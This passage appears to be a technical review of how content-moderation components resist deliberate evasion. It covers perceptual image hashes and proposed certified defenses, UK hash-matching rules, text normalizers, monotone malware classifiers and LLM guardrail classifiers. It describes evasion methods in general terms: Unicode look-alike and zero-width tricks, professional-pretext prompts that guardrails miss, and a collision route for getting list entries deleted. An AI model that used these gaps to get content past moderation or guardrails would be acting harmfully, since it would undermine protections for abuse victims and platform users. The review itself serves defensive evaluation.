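Dalins and colleagues tested edits that people make for ordinary reasons. Results for deliberate evasion are much less consistent. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are all notably robust, but earlier studies found that attackers could evade both hand-designed and learned hashes.

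Much of the disagreement is about what the attacker is allowed to do. Madden and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit images and see their hashes but does not know how the hash works. They allow about 5,000 queries per image and limit how much the attacker may change the picture. By their account, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye evaded PDQ in 73% of cases under a similar limit, but with up to eight million queries. Prokos and colleagues evaded PhotoDNA in 90% of cases with 30,000 queries and about twice the permitted change.

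Assuming that attackers can make only a limited number of queries is reasonable if the hash runs only on a company's servers. It makes little sense for PDQ, because the code is public and anyone can run it. The assumption fits PhotoDNA and the current NeuralHash better, though outsiders extracted the first version of NeuralHash. The usual advice is to assume that attackers know the system, so the studies with stronger attackers are the better guide.

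The definition of success matters at least as much. Madden and colleagues mainly count an attack as successful if at least 30% of the hash bits change, because most unrelated images differ by more than that. But an attacker who wants to evade a list only has to get past the match limit. For PDQ that takes 32 changed bits, or 12.5%. A common limit for NeuralHash is 20 of its 96 bits, or 21%. The same experiments, on 100 photos, look different at lower thresholds:

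| Hash | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |

The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case. At Meta's own limit, PDQ's figure would be somewhere between 10% and 64%, and NeuralHash's between 28% and 77%. Even by the strictest count, PhotoDNA failed in 92% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with "notable robustness". (PhotoDNA systems normally compare the 144 numbers directly, so none of the columns corresponds exactly to their match limit.)

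PDQ resisted this restricted attacker better than the other two. Madden and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to hash bits flipping unpredictably when the image changes slightly, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from queries how to adjust the image. This is similar to the obfuscated gradients that made several image defenses look robust until someone designed a better attack.

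They propose to strengthen the effect by flipping some bits of every hash at random. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the best success rate at the 30% threshold fell from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. But a tenth of PDQ's bits is about 26, and two PDQ hashes match only if they differ in at most 31 bits. An innocent edit that changes 10 bits would bring the total difference to about 34 on average, so the copy would no longer match.

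Attackers may also want to cause collisions, for instance to get innocent images reported or to overload reviewers. Madden and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind within the limits they set. Prokos and colleagues had produced collisions for both PhotoDNA and PDQ, but with far more queries and more visible changes.

### A trained hash with provable bounds

In 2025, Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CertPHash*, presented the first perceptual hash with proofs against both evasion and collisions. It is a neural network that learns to imitate an existing hash such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. After a warm-up phase, training minimizes

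L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision

The first term is an upper bound on how far the network's output can be from the original hash when an attacker changes the image within a set limit. The second penalizes cases where the outputs for two different images could come within the match limit of each other. Interval bounds and tighter variants provide the worst cases, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

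Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by making all hashes alike. When Yang and colleagues left it out, false matches rose sharply.

Their headline results are a certified no-evasion rate of 100% and a certified no-collision rate of 95%, for a network trained to withstand changes of eight shades in every value. The two figures come from different networks:

| | No evasion | No collision |
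|---|---|---|
| Images | 64×64 photos | 28×28 handwritten digits |
| Hash that the network imitates | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
| Match limit | 1,800 | 90 of 256 bits |
| CertPHash | 100% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.01% | 0% |

The figures for adversarial training mean only that the verifier could prove almost nothing about that hash. CertPHash was also much more robust in an actual attack. With changes of around nine shades, 69% of the photos evaded the adversarially trained hash and 1% evaded CertPHash.

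The match limits are loose. PhotoDNA's limit of 1,800 applies to the sum of the differences over 144 numbers, which allows an average difference of 12.5 per number. The PDQ limit of 90 is almost three times the limit Meta recommends. If all hash bits were independent coin flips, two unrelated images would match with a probability of about 10⁻³⁷ at Meta's limit and about one in a million at 90. At 90, an unrelated image would therefore match, on average, about one hash on a list of a million.

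The collision proof also covers only images within 96 shades of each digit, so a match from further away is still possible. For each digit, the verifier works backwards from the hash to the images in that range that could produce a match, and checks that the sets for different digits don't overlap. When Yang and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with changes of about 13 shades, 21% of the digits matched a different digit. The attack succeeded less often on photos. Of 6,000 harmless portraits, none matched a hash from a list of 6,000 explicit images after changes of eight shades, and 0.04% did after changes of 16.

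#### What the trained hash loses

Yang and colleagues found no loss of function in CertPHash. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, an edited copy was closer to its original than an unrelated image was 98% of the time with CertPHash, compared with 93% for PhotoDNA, 92% for PDQ and 84% for NeuralHash. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary network, but computing a hash takes no longer.

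However, this measure only compares distances and does not give the rate of false matches at a particular limit. A platform compares each upload with a whole list, so false matches that are rare for a single pair become common. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested two versions of CertPHash on 2,000 pairs of unrelated photos, with a limit of 20% of the bits. The version that imitates PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of the pairs. At that rate, an innocent photo would match, on average, 59 entries on a list of 1,000.

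The version that imitates PDQ matched every pair because its hashes were too alike to distinguish one photo from another, yet strong attacks still evaded it in 94.7% of cases. This comparison may be unfair, because Yang and colleagues trained their PDQ version on handwritten digits. But Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, found a related problem by measuring entropy, which is 1 if a bit is equally often 0 and 1 across many images and 0 if it never changes. On 1,000 photos, the bits of PDQ had an average entropy of 1.00, while the bits of the CertPHash version of PDQ averaged 0.43 to 0.50. A 256-bit hash with such predictable bits distinguishes far fewer images than its length suggests.

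The two critical studies share several researchers, who were presenting alternatives to CertPHash. An independent test on a large collection of ordinary photos, using the matching thresholds that platforms use, would be more informative than either study.

### Comparing noisy copies

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, DualShield, that works with existing learned hashes. It applies randomized smoothing to the comparison, adding noise to both the upload and the listed image. It also changes each original slightly before publication, so that later copies are harder to push past the match limit.

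Eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and the two versions of CertPHash, were tested against attackers with full knowledge of the system. The average success rate across three sizes of attack fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. For each size, the table shows how many shades every value would change by if the attacker spread the change evenly.

| Size of the attack | No defense | Noisy comparison only | Noisy comparison and altered originals |
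|---|---|---|---|
| 12 shades | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 26 shades | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 52 shades | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Average | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |

The largest attacks damage the picture badly, so the upper rows are more relevant to an attacker who wants a usable copy. However, Sun and colleagues do not say that their attack averages over the noise, and averaging made a large difference in earlier experiments with noisy image classifiers. The true success rates may therefore be higher.

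For safety work, the column for noisy comparison alone is usually the relevant one, because abuse images and terrorist videos are already in circulation when a platform first learns of them and can't be altered before publication, as a photo agency's pictures can. Noisy comparison alone left 43.8% of the attacks successful on average. That average includes the two versions of CertPHash, which no attack evaded once noisy comparison was in place. The average for the other six hashes was 58%. Against attackers without access to the hash's internals, noisy comparison alone reduced the success rate only from 20.6% to 18.0%.

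Noisy comparison also requires the listed image itself, so a platform that receives only hashes from another organization can't add noise to the originals. The organization would have to supply many noisy hashes for every image.

#### How large the certified radius is

The proof covers changes to the upload up to a length of about 0.3. Sun and colleagues use 512×512 colour images, each with 786,432 values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.3, spread evenly, shifts each value by 0.09 of a shade. On a 224×224 image, it would shift each value by 0.2 of a shade. Rounding the values of a 512×512 image to whole shades typically changes the image by a length of about 1.0, more than three times the certified radius.

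The radius is so similar for all eight hashes because the method limits how large it can be. With 5,000 unanimous votes and noise of strength 0.1, no hash can get a radius above 0.2993, and seven of the eight reached that limit. Raising it would take stronger noise or more votes. Stronger noise could make true copies fail to match, and more votes would add computing time, which Sun and colleagues already list as a problem for future work.

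The certificate is therefore far too small to rule out the attacks in the table, the smallest of which has length 40. CertPHash certifies much larger changes, but on small images and with many more false matches.

#### The loss in cropping and rotation

The proof does not cover geometric edits, and the defense made several hashes worse at recognizing images edited this way. Sun and colleagues tested light edits, cropping to 90% of the width and height and rotating by two degrees. The table shows the share of edited copies that each of three hashes missed.

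| Hash and edit | No defense | Noisy comparison only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, crop | 0% | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| NeuralHash, rotation | 0% | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| SSCD, crop | 2.0% | 35.0% | 79.3% |
| SSCD, rotation | 1.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% |
| HybridHash, crop | 0% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| HybridHash, rotation | 0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

SSCD is a network for finding edited copies of images, so missing four-fifths of the lightly cropped ones defeats much of its purpose. HybridHash missed very few and also resisted nearly all attacks. The averages hide these differences, so an operator would have to test the particular hash in use.

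### Strengthening PDQ's weakest bits

Jiang and colleagues designed RD-PHash, which modifies PDQ and pHash themselves instead of adding comparisons around a hash. They start from the distance between each number and the median, which they call the bit's margin. In most photos, a few broad patterns are strong and the rest are faint. The faint patterns have small margins, so an attacker can flip many of their bits with a change that viewers hardly notice.

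RD-PHash adds one step before the comparison with the median. It multiplies the list of numbers by a fixed random matrix that preserves lengths, so that each new number is a mixture of all the old ones. A case with two numbers and a threshold of 0 shows the effect:

| | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 10 and 1 | 7.8 and 6.4 |
| Sum of their squares | 101 | 101 |
| Smallest change that flips one bit | 1 | 6.4 |
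| Smallest change that flips both bits | 10.05 | 10.05 |

Mixing makes it much harder to flip the weaker bit but no harder to flip both. If the numbers were 10 and 9, however, mixing would produce 13.4 and 0.7, making the weaker bit easier to flip. Photos rarely have patterns of such equal strength, so this should matter little on average.

Jiang and colleagues measured up to 71% fewer flipped bits with the defense than with the original hashes or CertPHash, under the same limit on how much the attacker could change the image. The tests used 400 photos and AI-generated images, and included attackers who knew the matrix. The average entropy of the bits stayed at 1.00 for PDQ and fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for pHash. The hashes also tolerated cropping and rotation better in these tests, which is unusual for a defense against deliberate attacks.

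Reducing the number of flipped bits may not reduce evasion. If an attack flips 60% of PDQ's bits and RD-PHash cuts that by 71%, about 17% still flip, which is enough for the copy to evade a match limit of 12%. Jiang and colleagues report the share of flipped bits but not how many images evaded a match limit.

Mixing also has limits. If the mixed numbers follow a bell curve around the median, an eighth of them, or 32, lie within 0.16 standard deviations of it. An attacker could flip the corresponding 32 bits, enough to exceed PDQ's limit for a match, by changing the list by only about 3% of its length as a vector.

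RD-PHash has no certificate yet, although Jiang and colleagues plan to add one. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, but it alters every hash. Nobody can convert an old PDQ hash, because it does not contain the strengths that the matrix mixes, so whoever holds the original images would have to recompute the whole list.

### Hand-designed or learned

Neither hand-designed nor learned hashes withstand a determined attacker who knows how they work. In tests by Sun and colleagues, such attacks always evaded NeuralHash and five other learned hashes when the hashes had no defense. No one tested PDQ against these attacks, so the only direct comparison comes from experiments by Madden and colleagues with a restricted attacker. PDQ did better than NeuralHash there, but it also did better than PhotoDNA, which is hand-designed too, so the advantage seems to come from PDQ's particular design.

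Learned hashes do better with light cropping and rotation. NeuralHash missed none of the lightly edited copies in the tests by Sun and colleagues, whereas slight cropping broke many of PDQ's matches in the police test. The advantage disappears with larger edits. Madden and colleagues also edited 1,000 photos without trying to deceive the hash. The table shows the share of these photos that would no longer match, given as a range because their thresholds lie on either side of the usual limits.

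| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 0% |
| Resizing | 0–27% | 0% |
| Darkening towards the corners | 67–88% | 57–82% |
| Rotation by a random angle | 100% | 96–100% |

Yang and colleagues ranked NeuralHash last, with a score of 0.84 against PDQ's 0.92, but they averaged over many severe edits and used images of only 64×64 pixels. CertPHash performed best on large rotations and crops in their tests. Its training included rotated and cropped copies, so a learned hash can evidently acquire this tolerance through such training.

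In theory, PDQ should produce fewer false matches than NeuralHash. If every bit were a coin flip, two unrelated images would fall within NeuralHash's limit of 20 differing bits out of 96 with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻³⁷ for PDQ. Real hashes are less random. Madden and colleagues found many pairs of unrelated images whose NeuralHashes differed in only about 30% of the bits, while coin flips would put nearly all pairs close to 50%. Sun and colleagues found no false NeuralHash matches among 2,000 pairs, but that sample is too small to detect a rate of one in 100,000, which would produce 10,000 false matches in a billion comparisons.

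An operator who mainly needs to find re-saved, resized or captioned copies therefore has little reason to replace PDQ with a learned hash. Where cropping is common, running a learned hash alongside PDQ would catch more copies, but it would also combine the false matches of both.

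## How deployed moderation systems use fixed components

Platforms usually run several components on the same upload. They check images against a hash list and run a learned classifier on them. They normalize text before classifying it, and people review some of what these systems flag. Guardrail classifiers do similar work on a language model's prompts and replies.

| Component | Fixed part | Where the fixed part sits |
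|---|---|---|
| Hash list | the hash (if people designed it), the list and the match limit | beside the image classifier |
| Text normalizer | all of it | before word lists and text classifiers |
| Malware classifier | the rules that turn a program into features | before the learned part |
| Guardrail classifier | the written instructions around each prompt | around the input to the learned part |

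An image classifier normally receives the image, not its hash, so a hash list can't make the classifier harder to fool. The other fixed parts in the table do affect what a learned component receives. Microsoft has also used fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when part of a file changes, as the front end to a neural network that detects malware.

The response to a detection also depends on the component that made it. Scheffler and Mayer suggest that an operator who relies on machine learning instead of a list may need to respond less severely or be more open with users, because the detection is less certain.

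### Hash matching as a legal requirement

In the US, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children began collecting hashes of child abuse images in the early 2000s, and expanded the practice in 2008 when it adopted PhotoDNA. Scheffler and Mayer still describe hash matching as best practice for such images. They add that companies or researchers have tried or proposed using it for terrorist content, misinformation and suspicious links.

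UK law now pushes companies towards hash matching. In its *Statement* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom decided to recommend it for intimate images shared without consent, as part of a code of practice under the Online Safety Act. According to the UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a company that follows every relevant measure in the code automatically counts as compliant, but it may use other measures if it can show that they meet its duties equally well. Most companies will presumably follow the code.

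The text of the measure is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). It covers services at high risk of this abuse if they are pornography sites, file-sharing services or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and large services even at medium risk. It applies only to content that users post publicly, so private messages are outside it. These services should

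- use a perceptual hash, or exact matching for videos if their list doesn't support perceptual matching,
- check old uploads within a reasonable time, and new ones before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards,
- have human moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches,
- balance precision (the share of matches that are correct) against recall (the share of abusive images that the system finds), and review that balance at least every six months.

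By early September, Ofcom (2026) was warning companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate image abuse in place.

Two of the detailed rules deal with collisions. If nobody checked an image when its hash was added to a list, a service must review the first match with that hash before it treats further matches as illegal. If the service changes its match limit, the next match counts as a first match again, because a looser limit can produce new collisions.

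The other rule concerns deleting entries. Suppose a holiday photo matches a listed PDQ hash, but 20 of the 256 bits differ. The entry may well be correct and the match a coincidence, in which case deleting the entry would let a real abuse image through. Ofcom therefore lets a moderator conclude from a matching photo that the entry is wrong only if the two hashes are identical. An attacker who knows a listed hash and can build an innocent picture with the same hash might be able to exploit this rule, because a moderator who sees that picture might delete a genuine entry.

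A service must consider how common the abuse is on its platform, what share of its matches are wrong, and how well it finds the wrong ones when it sets the balance between precision and recall. None of these factors requires it to test for deliberate evasion, so it could consider all three carefully without finding out how many matches it loses when people crop their uploads. It must keep a written record of how it chose the balance, but the measure does not require it to publish that record.

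On 16 November 2026 the government laid measures before Parliament that would extend hash matching to child abuse images on pornography sites and to terrorist material on other platforms (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The amendments on intimate images had to lie before Parliament for 40 days and take effect 21 days after Ofcom issued them. On the same timetable, the new measures would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. They also include steps against unknown child abuse images, which a hash list cannot match.

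None of these measures sets a minimum accuracy. A separate power would let Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology, but only after the government approves and publishes minimum accuracy standards and Ofcom or another body accredits products against them. Ofcom sent the government its final advice on the standards in May 2026.

### Cleaning text before the classifier

A basic normalizer for a list of forbidden words takes only a few lines of code. The example below disguises the word "scam" with a capital S, a Cyrillic с, an accent and a wide ｍ from an East Asian font.

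| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | Sсáｍ |
| 1. Change capitals to lowercase | sсáｍ |
| 2. Replace look-alikes that are in a table | scáｍ |
| 3. Separate accents from letters (NFD) | sca + accent + ｍ |
| 4. Delete the accents | scaｍ |
| 5. Replace remaining variants with plain characters (NFKC) | scam |

Anyone who reads the steps can also find ways around them. No step deletes invisible characters, so a zero-width space in the middle of the word survives. The order of the steps causes another problem. Unicode's mathematical bold 𝐒 has no lowercase form, so step 1 doesn't change it. If the table doesn't list it, step 5 turns it into an ordinary capital S, and the resulting "Scam" doesn't match the lowercase "scam" on the list. Running NFKC first would fix this, and such a gap is easier to find and repair here than in a neural network.

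Moderation API, a commercial filtering service, normalizes text by default before applying word lists and classifiers. Its normalizer is more selective than the one above. It checks each word and rewrites only those that show signs of disguise, such as mixed alphabets, invisible characters or excessive accents. It changes "Buy сhеар vіаgrа", which contains Cyrillic letters, to "Buy cheap viagra", but leaves a Russian message unchanged.

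Moderation API overstates the case when it says this method works because genuine foreign words have no look-alike. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, looks exactly like the English "cop" because each of its three letters looks like a Latin one. No rule can tell from the word alone whether the sender wrote Russian or disguised an English word. The rest of the message usually makes this clear, but it may not in a chat that mixes the two languages.

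Moderation API also reports disguised characters as a separate signal, preserving information that a normalizer would otherwise remove. An ordinary writer has little reason to put a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "viagra", so the disguise is evidence of spam. Customers can use the signal to block a message or send it to a reviewer, who sees the original text with the suspicious characters highlighted because a disguised message otherwise looks normal on the screen.

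The company says normalization adds negligible delay and requires no extra model run. Its documentation gives no figures for how many disguised messages still get through or how many innocent words the normalizer rewrites.

### Malware classifiers that ignore harmless features

Antivirus software provides the clearest case of a deployed security classifier with a provable property. Malware authors often disguise a harmful program by adding harmless material to it. This material lowers an ordinary classifier's estimate that the program is harmful, and enough of it lets the program through.

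A monotone classifier can't make this mistake, because adding a feature can raise its score or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 4, above which the classifier blocks a program:

| | Ordinary classifier | Monotone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts many files | +3 | +3 |
| Hides its own code | +2 | +2 |
| Contains text from a computer game | −4 | 0 |
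| Score of a malicious program with the first two features | 5 | 5 |
| Score after its author adds text from a game | 1 | 5 |
| Score of a real game with all three features | 1 | 5 |

The last row shows the drawback of the monotone classifier, which blocks the real game because it cannot use the evidence that would have cleared it. To avoid such false alarms, its operator has to raise the threshold, which lets more malware through.

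#### Coding the features

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe a program by a list of ones and zeros. They write x ≤ x′ if every feature that is 1 in x is also 1 in x′. The classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

This protects against attackers who can turn zeros into ones but not ones into zeros. Much of the work therefore went into coding the features so that every easy edit goes in that direction:

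- A program can easily load a library it doesn't need, but it can't easily do without one it uses. The feature is 1 if the program loads the library.
- Removing a digital signature is easy, while getting one from a trusted company is hard. The feature is therefore 1 if the signature is missing.
- Attackers can easily switch between packers, which are tools that hide a program's code. A single feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
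- For counts, such as the number of files a program opens, there is one feature for "at least 2", one for "at least 4" and so on. Opening more files can only add ones.

Some features, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, can change easily in both directions. Incer and colleagues dropped these, which left 8 of 13 categories and about half of the 200,000 features.

The design has the form g(a(x)), where a is a hand-designed encoding of the program and g is learned. The guarantee needs both parts. The encoding ensures that easy edits only add ones, and the constraint on g ensures that added ones never lower the score. An exactly invariant front end must give the original and edited programs the same output, but a can give them different outputs as long as the edit only adds ones. The guarantee has no radius, so it holds however many features the attacker adds.

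#### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues tested the method on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000, as an antivirus company would have to. The ordinary classifier used all the features.

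| Classifier | Malware caught | False alarms | Malware caught despite any permitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 0.9% | no guarantee |
| Monotone | 61.9% | 1.0% | at least 61.9% |
| Both, blocking if either one objects | about 73% | about 1.1% | at least 56% |

The monotone classifier's detection rate was almost 13 percentage points lower than the ordinary classifier's. Incer and colleagues call this the cost of security, but the two classifiers differ in their features as well as in the constraint, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from each. The ordinary classifier's higher detection rate is also of little use against a capable attacker. In earlier work with the same data, attackers who knew the model had to change only five features on average to evade it.

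Combining the two classifiers recovers nearly all of the loss. Their false alarms add up, apart from those they share, so each has to run at a stricter threshold, which lowers the share of programs with guaranteed detection from 61.9% to 56%. The ordinary classifier catches another 17%, but edits can still hide those programs from it.

No guarantee covers malware that the classifier misses from the start, and the classifier misses a larger share as malware changes. The monotone classifier trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first and 44% of malware from June 2014, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, so both need regular retraining.

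#### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft put its first monotone models into the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, after reading this research, and later increased the number to three. The antivirus already worked in layers. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes small models on the user's computer as the first layer and larger ones in the cloud behind them. Running a model in the cloud makes evasion harder because attackers can't test new malware against it without Microsoft seeing every test.

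As in the experiment, the monotone models catch less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both. Each month, one of the monotone models protects about 200,000 devices from malware that no other model would have blocked. Microsoft also says these models are key to stopping a published attack in which researchers got known malware past an ordinary learned classifier by adding text from a computer game.

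The two designs treat digital signatures differently. Incer and colleagues trust a short list of well-known signers and assume attackers can't get their signatures. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates altogether. Microsoft reports that several malware families carried valid certificates, often because criminals had impersonated real companies to get them. A newly impersonated company would not be on the short list, but a key stolen from a listed company would defeat the guarantee, which holds only if the edits assumed to be hard for attackers really are hard.

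The guarantee may also not hold for Defender as a whole. In the experiment, the combined system blocks a program if either classifier flags it, so the monotone classifier can block it alone. Microsoft instead feeds the outputs of all its models into another model, which makes the decision. If harmless additions lower the ordinary models' scores, the final score could fall too, unless that last model is also built to prevent it.

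The same idea works for programs that a scanner watches while they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes neural networks in which each new line in the log of a program's actions can raise the score but never lower it. The scanner can then stop a program as soon as the score passes the threshold, because nothing the program does later can lower the score.

Text is a harder case because added words can make a message harmless. "I will hurt you" is a threat, but "I will hurt you is my favourite line in the play" is not, and a monotone classifier that flags the first would have to flag the second. The constraint seems better suited to spam, where padding an advertisement with innocent words doesn't change what the sender is selling.

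### Guardrail classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Fixed filters for language models are often very simple. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) presents a security layer for personal AI assistants that filters content with a small set of keywords and text patterns. Organizations can add learned guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to make deeper judgments. The software passes all 95 of its adversarial tests, some of which try to evade the filter, but its developer wrote those tests, so the result is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

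Learned guardrails have a different weakness in that their accuracy can drop sharply on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

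Most of the new prompts hide their purpose behind a professional pretext. In one, the sender claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Requests with this kind of business pretext were the hardest, with an error rate of 96.8% across all models. The published prompts tend to be blunter, for example asking for a script that hijacks someone's computer.

A character normalizer would not help here, because the supplier's question uses ordinary English letters and reaches the guardrail unchanged. A typo encoding would not help either, because the question has no typos to correct.

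The gap is less general than it first appears, however. Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts. But about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a model that passes nearly everything would score much better on the published set. The totals in the paper are enough to work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each model caught:

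| Model | All prompts, published | All prompts, new | Harmful only, published | Harmful only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two better models show a real drop. The other two missed most harmful prompts of both kinds, and LlamaGuard-3-8B shows no clear drop.

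The new prompts are also a small sample that Young wrote with particular weaknesses in mind, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, one prompt labeled as an attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a company's security staff might well ask. The models may have seen the published prompts in training, as Young suspects, but a difference in difficulty between the two sets would produce the same gap. Young did not test commercial systems such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

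Each guardrail wraps the prompt in fixed instructions that tell the model how to classify it, and these did make a difference. Young tried seven versions on five models. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google model, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. For some models, the choice of instructions matters more than most of the front ends that researchers have tested on text.

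### A small rise in false alarms at scale

Any front end that merges inputs can add false alarms, and an increase that is barely measurable in an experiment can overwhelm a large service. In a hypothetical example, a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A new front end raises the share of harmful messages the classifier catches from 90% to 95%, but also raises the share of harmless messages it flags (the false positive rate) from 0.1% to 0.3%.

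| Per day | Without the front end | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 24% |

The front end catches 500 more harmful messages a day and adds about 20,000 wrong flags, or 40 for each extra catch. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per flag, reviewing the wrong flags takes an extra 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Without moderators, about 20,000 more harmless messages would be blocked each day.

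This may be worthwhile for threats of violence, but it almost certainly isn't for spam. An operator could make a fairer comparison by raising the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 0.1%, then checking whether the classifier still catches more than 90%. Few of the experiments on text front ends include this comparison.

Most of those experiments are also too small to detect such a change. Among 1,000 harmless messages, the classifier would wrongly flag one on average without the front end and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kezins and colleagues used 100 harmless messages in their tests of guardrail classifiers, and Young used 510. An operator with millions of messages a day could measure the difference within hours.

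### What public figures leave out

Operators publish few figures, and most describe a whole system. For example, the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's newer guardrail combines correct and incorrect flags from every stage. If the system contained a normalizer, nobody could tell from this rate whether it helped.

Detection counts are hard to interpret. If a platform reports twice as many hash matches as the year before, its hash may have become better at recognizing edited copies, its list may have grown, or people may have uploaded more abuse images. The count also excludes successful evasions, because a message that evades the classifier looks like a harmless one in the operator's records.

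One of Microsoft's monotone models protects 200,000 devices a month when no other model does. This is the closest thing to a published figure for a single component, and it shows that the model adds to the protection the rest of the system provides. But Microsoft doesn't say how many harmless programs the model blocks or how much malware gets past all the models together, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate or an evasion rate from the figure.

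Operators could measure much more without exposing anyone to extra risk. A platform could run its classifier on both the original and the normalized text of each message, record both results and act on only one. Moderators would then label a sample of the messages on which the results differ, which would show how many catches and false alarms the normalizer adds. Moderation API already lets its customers record disguised text without acting on it. The comparison would still omit messages that the classifier misses in both forms. To estimate their number, the platform would have to plant test messages or wait for users to report real ones.
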